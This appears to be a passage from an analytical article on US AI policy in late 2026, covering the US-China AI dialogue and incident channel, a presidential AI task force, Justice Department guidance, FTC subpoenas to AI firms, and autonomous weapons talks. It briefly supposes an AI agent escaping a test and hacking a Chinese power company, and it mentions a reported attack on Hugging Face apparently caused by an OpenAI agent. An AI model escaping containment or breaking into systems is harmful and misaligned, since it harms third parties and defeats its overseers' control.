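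The administration was already negotiating with China about AI when Trump spoke. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports. The two sides did not discuss American export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

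Xi was in the United States from Wednesday to Friday of that week. Hours before the two presidents met on Thursday 24 September, Trump posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

The two men then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that the two countries might compete but could "cooperate even more", that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and that "AI must be kept under human control". The ministry also reported that Trump said AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it.

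The ministry's wording sounds unlike anything Trump had said about AI in public that month. The White House had not published its own account by Friday morning, so the ministry's version is better evidence of what Beijing wanted people to hear than of how Trump spoke. Trump was partly right about China's position. Xi had not asked for slower development, but he did want the two governments to work together.

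Late on Friday the White House announced the results in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). China's State Council published its own version the next day, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They agree on nearly everything:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
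| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government did not use the term in its own statement, and neither did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *Urgent* (2026).

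Both governments said they would "establish" a channel, though they still had to build it. Some reports understated this commitment, saying the two leaders had agreed only to "explore" a "notification mechanism", which was close to Bessent's language before the summit.

### What an incident channel could do

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators would find an attack coming from American computers and might reasonably conclude that the US government was behind it. Washington might prevent retaliation if it could quickly explain that the attack was an accident and say how to stop the agent.

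OpenAI did not take responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face until five days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Two rival militaries might not be able to wait as long as these two American companies did.

The channel differed from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, to which many people compared it. A government knows when it has launched a missile, but may not know that a private company has lost control of an agent. No federal law specifically required AI companies to report such incidents to Washington, so American officials might have nothing to tell Beijing until a company chose to report one. Berkowitz also points out that the two governments had not said which incidents would count or what each would have to disclose.

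The channel would also help only if China used it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Chinese and American officials had already held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

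Trump revived the idea on a visit to China in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they named those talks and set a date for them, and the main addition was the incident channel.

There is little sign of progress since then. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, were still discussing how the dialogue might work in early October. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) links the next exchange to the Asia-Pacific summit that China was hosting in Shenzhen in November. It is unclear whether that exchange produced anything.

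Even a working channel would deal only with the consequences of an accident. It would not restrict how either country builds AI, whereas Amodei's global coordination was supposed to make accidents less likely. Still, the channel would require the two governments to share information they might prefer to hide, and any later agreement with inspections would require them to share much more.

### The dinner and the company meeting

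Trump had not commented on his planned dinner with Amodei by the evening of 28 September, ABC News reports. The invitation was a change, because two weeks earlier Trump had boasted of restraining Amodei.

Trump also met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies that week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The most formal product of Tuesday 29 September, the day planned for the meeting, was the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which put the new name into use across the executive branch.

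### The "Super Intelligence Force"

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Trump said the purpose of the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes a broader job that includes coordinating the government's work on AI and its dealings with industry and the public.

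The Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, companies that run critical infrastructure, and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Pope Leo had suggested a similar list of groups on his plane six days earlier, though there is no evidence that Trump took the idea from him.

The Force is a task force, despite its name. A president can create one without Congress, but can give it only powers that the law already gives to the president or to its members. It cannot license a model or fine a company unless an existing law allows one of the agencies involved to do so. The next president could abolish it on their first day in office.

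Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term, so he knows how an agency makes companies disclose information they would rather keep private. But he now coordinates the intelligence agencies, which gives him a good view of foreign threats and of what China is building, and much less authority over American AI laboratories.

### The Justice Department after the speech

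Trump's claim about the Justice Department became more accurate after he made it. In early November the department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. The task force is also the department's main link to Clayton's Force, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors judging compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI. A compliance programme is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting wrongdoing. Prosecutors consider how good a company's programme is when deciding whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek.

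The guidance therefore gives companies a reason to test their agents carefully, keep records and report problems, because doing so may earn them gentler treatment if something later goes wrong. This is the closest the administration has come to setting expectations in advance. The guidance also covers companies that only use AI, so it reaches most large American businesses. Under Biden in 2024, the department had already told prosecutors to ask how companies manage the risks of AI.

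But the guidance does not make careless behaviour illegal. It matters only when prosecutors have a possible crime to investigate, and an accident with an AI agent may not be one. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intentionally access a computer without permission. Prosecutors would have a clear case against a person who told an agent to break into a bank's computers, but they would have trouble showing that anybody intended the break-in if it happened during a test that was supposed to stay inside the laboratory.

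The attack on Hugging Face began in much the same way, so the guidance would do little about the kind of accident that worries Amodei most.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can act without proving a crime. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

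In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' October 2026 report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' report *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

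A subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation, but Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. When the FTC settles a data security case, it often requires the company to have an outside assessor check it regularly, sometimes for 20 years. A similar settlement over AI safety would be much like the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed, except that the company could not end the arrangement when it liked.

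A company illegally deceives its customers if it promises safeguards it does not have, so the FTC has more to check when a company publishes detailed safety commitments than when it promises nothing. If the inquiry ends badly for Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports, its competitors may decide to publish less.

The FTC began the inquiry in the summer, before Trump spoke. He may have had it in mind on 14 September when he boasted of his "REGULATORY power" over AI companies, although he did not mention it. The commission is formally separate from the White House, but Trump removed its two Democratic members in 2025, so its decisions are now unlikely to differ much from what his administration wants.

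### What Trump said in November

By the start of November, Trump sounded more open to rules on AI. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

A limit on the speed of AI development would satisfy Trump's condition if China also kept to it. He did not draw that conclusion himself and may not have intended to allow for it, but someone who wanted to persuade him to accept a verified agreement with Beijing could start from this remark.

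On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Bloomberg reported the remarks in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. They went further than his speech to the General Assembly, where he also used the word "any" but rejected only global control.

The two November statements are compatible if by guardrails he means light measures, such as voluntary standards or enforcing existing law. They are hard to reconcile with a licensing system or mandatory testing before release. "Robust" is vague enough that he could later sign a modest law and say he had never opposed it.

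### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Two days later, the United States had to deal with an international effort to regulate autonomous weapons, which António Guterres calls "killer robots". This effort was further along than any on frontier AI. Governments had discussed the weapons at the UN's arms talks in Geneva for 13 years, and on 21 November they agreed to start developing international rules.

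Experts now have two years to write a text on autonomous weapons, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's November 2026 report *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

The American delegation therefore got less delay than it wanted but kept open the question of whether the talks would produce a treaty. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so Washington could probably have stopped them from starting on the rules. It let them go ahead two months after Trump had rejected "any attempt" at a scheme to control AI. A defender could say that rules for weapons differ from rules for AI in general, and the US government has long treated them separately. Even so, the administration was willing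 to take part in a global negotiation about one use of AI as long as nobody had yet decided that the result would be a treaty.

It was also preparing to use such weapons. In December, DefenseScoop reported that an internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the military's drone programmes and begin work by 1 October 2027. A government building up its drone forces has a reason to avoid a strict treaty. China and Russia have the same reason, which is partly why any treaty will be hard to get.

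### Bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, which is much more than Trump has said he would accept.

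### What the administration refused and what it used

These acts fall into four kinds, and the administration treated them very differently.

| Kind of act | What the administration did | Refused or used? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding international rules | Rejected global control of AI in New York; proposed a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons in Geneva | Refused |
| Agreements between two states | Agreed with China on a dialogue and an incident channel | Used, but without limits on development |
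| Domestic law | Created a Justice Department task force and wrote guidance for prosecutors; opposed "robust" regulation | Used existing law and resisted strong new law |
| Executive pressure on single companies | Labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk; reportedly stalled Mythos | Used |

The FTC inquiry belongs partly to the last two rows. The commission is enforcing a general law, but it started with two companies, and one of them, Anthropic, was already in a dispute with the government. There is no public evidence that the White House ordered the inquiry to punish Anthropic. The reported safety incidents were reason enough to ask questions, and OpenAI, whose chief executive was on better terms with Trump, also received a subpoena.

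The administration had refused binding international rules since early 2025 and was still arguing against them in Geneva in November 2026.

The agreement with China is not a reversal either, because Trump and Xi had promised a dialogue in May and Bessent had proposed the incident system two days before the speech. The administration evidently saw no contradiction between rejecting global control and agreeing to exchange warnings with one other country.

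The clearest change came at home. According to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), Trump presented himself on 14 September as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Less than three months later, the government had a task force under a senior official, a second one in the Justice Department, and written guidance for prosecutors. The task forces have their own staff and deadlines, and they will probably produce more rules of some kind. But they enforce existing laws, which Trump had said all along were enough, so they carry out his policy more than they change it.

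Trump's tone changed more than his position. He went from alleging a "SICK conspiracy" to planning dinner with Amodei, and from speaking of one guardrail to not minding several. But the statement "we oppose any form of robust regulation" came after the friendlier remarks, and so far he has not publicly backed any of the three proposals in Congress. The change in tone could still be a sign that his position has moved, because he often changes how he talks about a policy before he changes the policy.

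Pressure has some advantages over rules. A president can apply it in a day, while Congress has failed for years to pass a law on frontier AI. Officials can also use it to respond to dangers that legislators didn't foresee, such as a sudden jump in a model's hacking ability.

The disadvantage is that companies cannot tell in advance what the government will punish. Anthropic lost its government work for keeping restrictions that many people would call responsible, and months later it had to answer questions about whether its safeguards were good enough. A company treated this way might well conclude that staying on good terms with the president matters more than being careful. Trump's own officials warn that regulation favours large, established companies, but discretionary power also puts start-ups at a disadvantage, because they rarely have access to the president.
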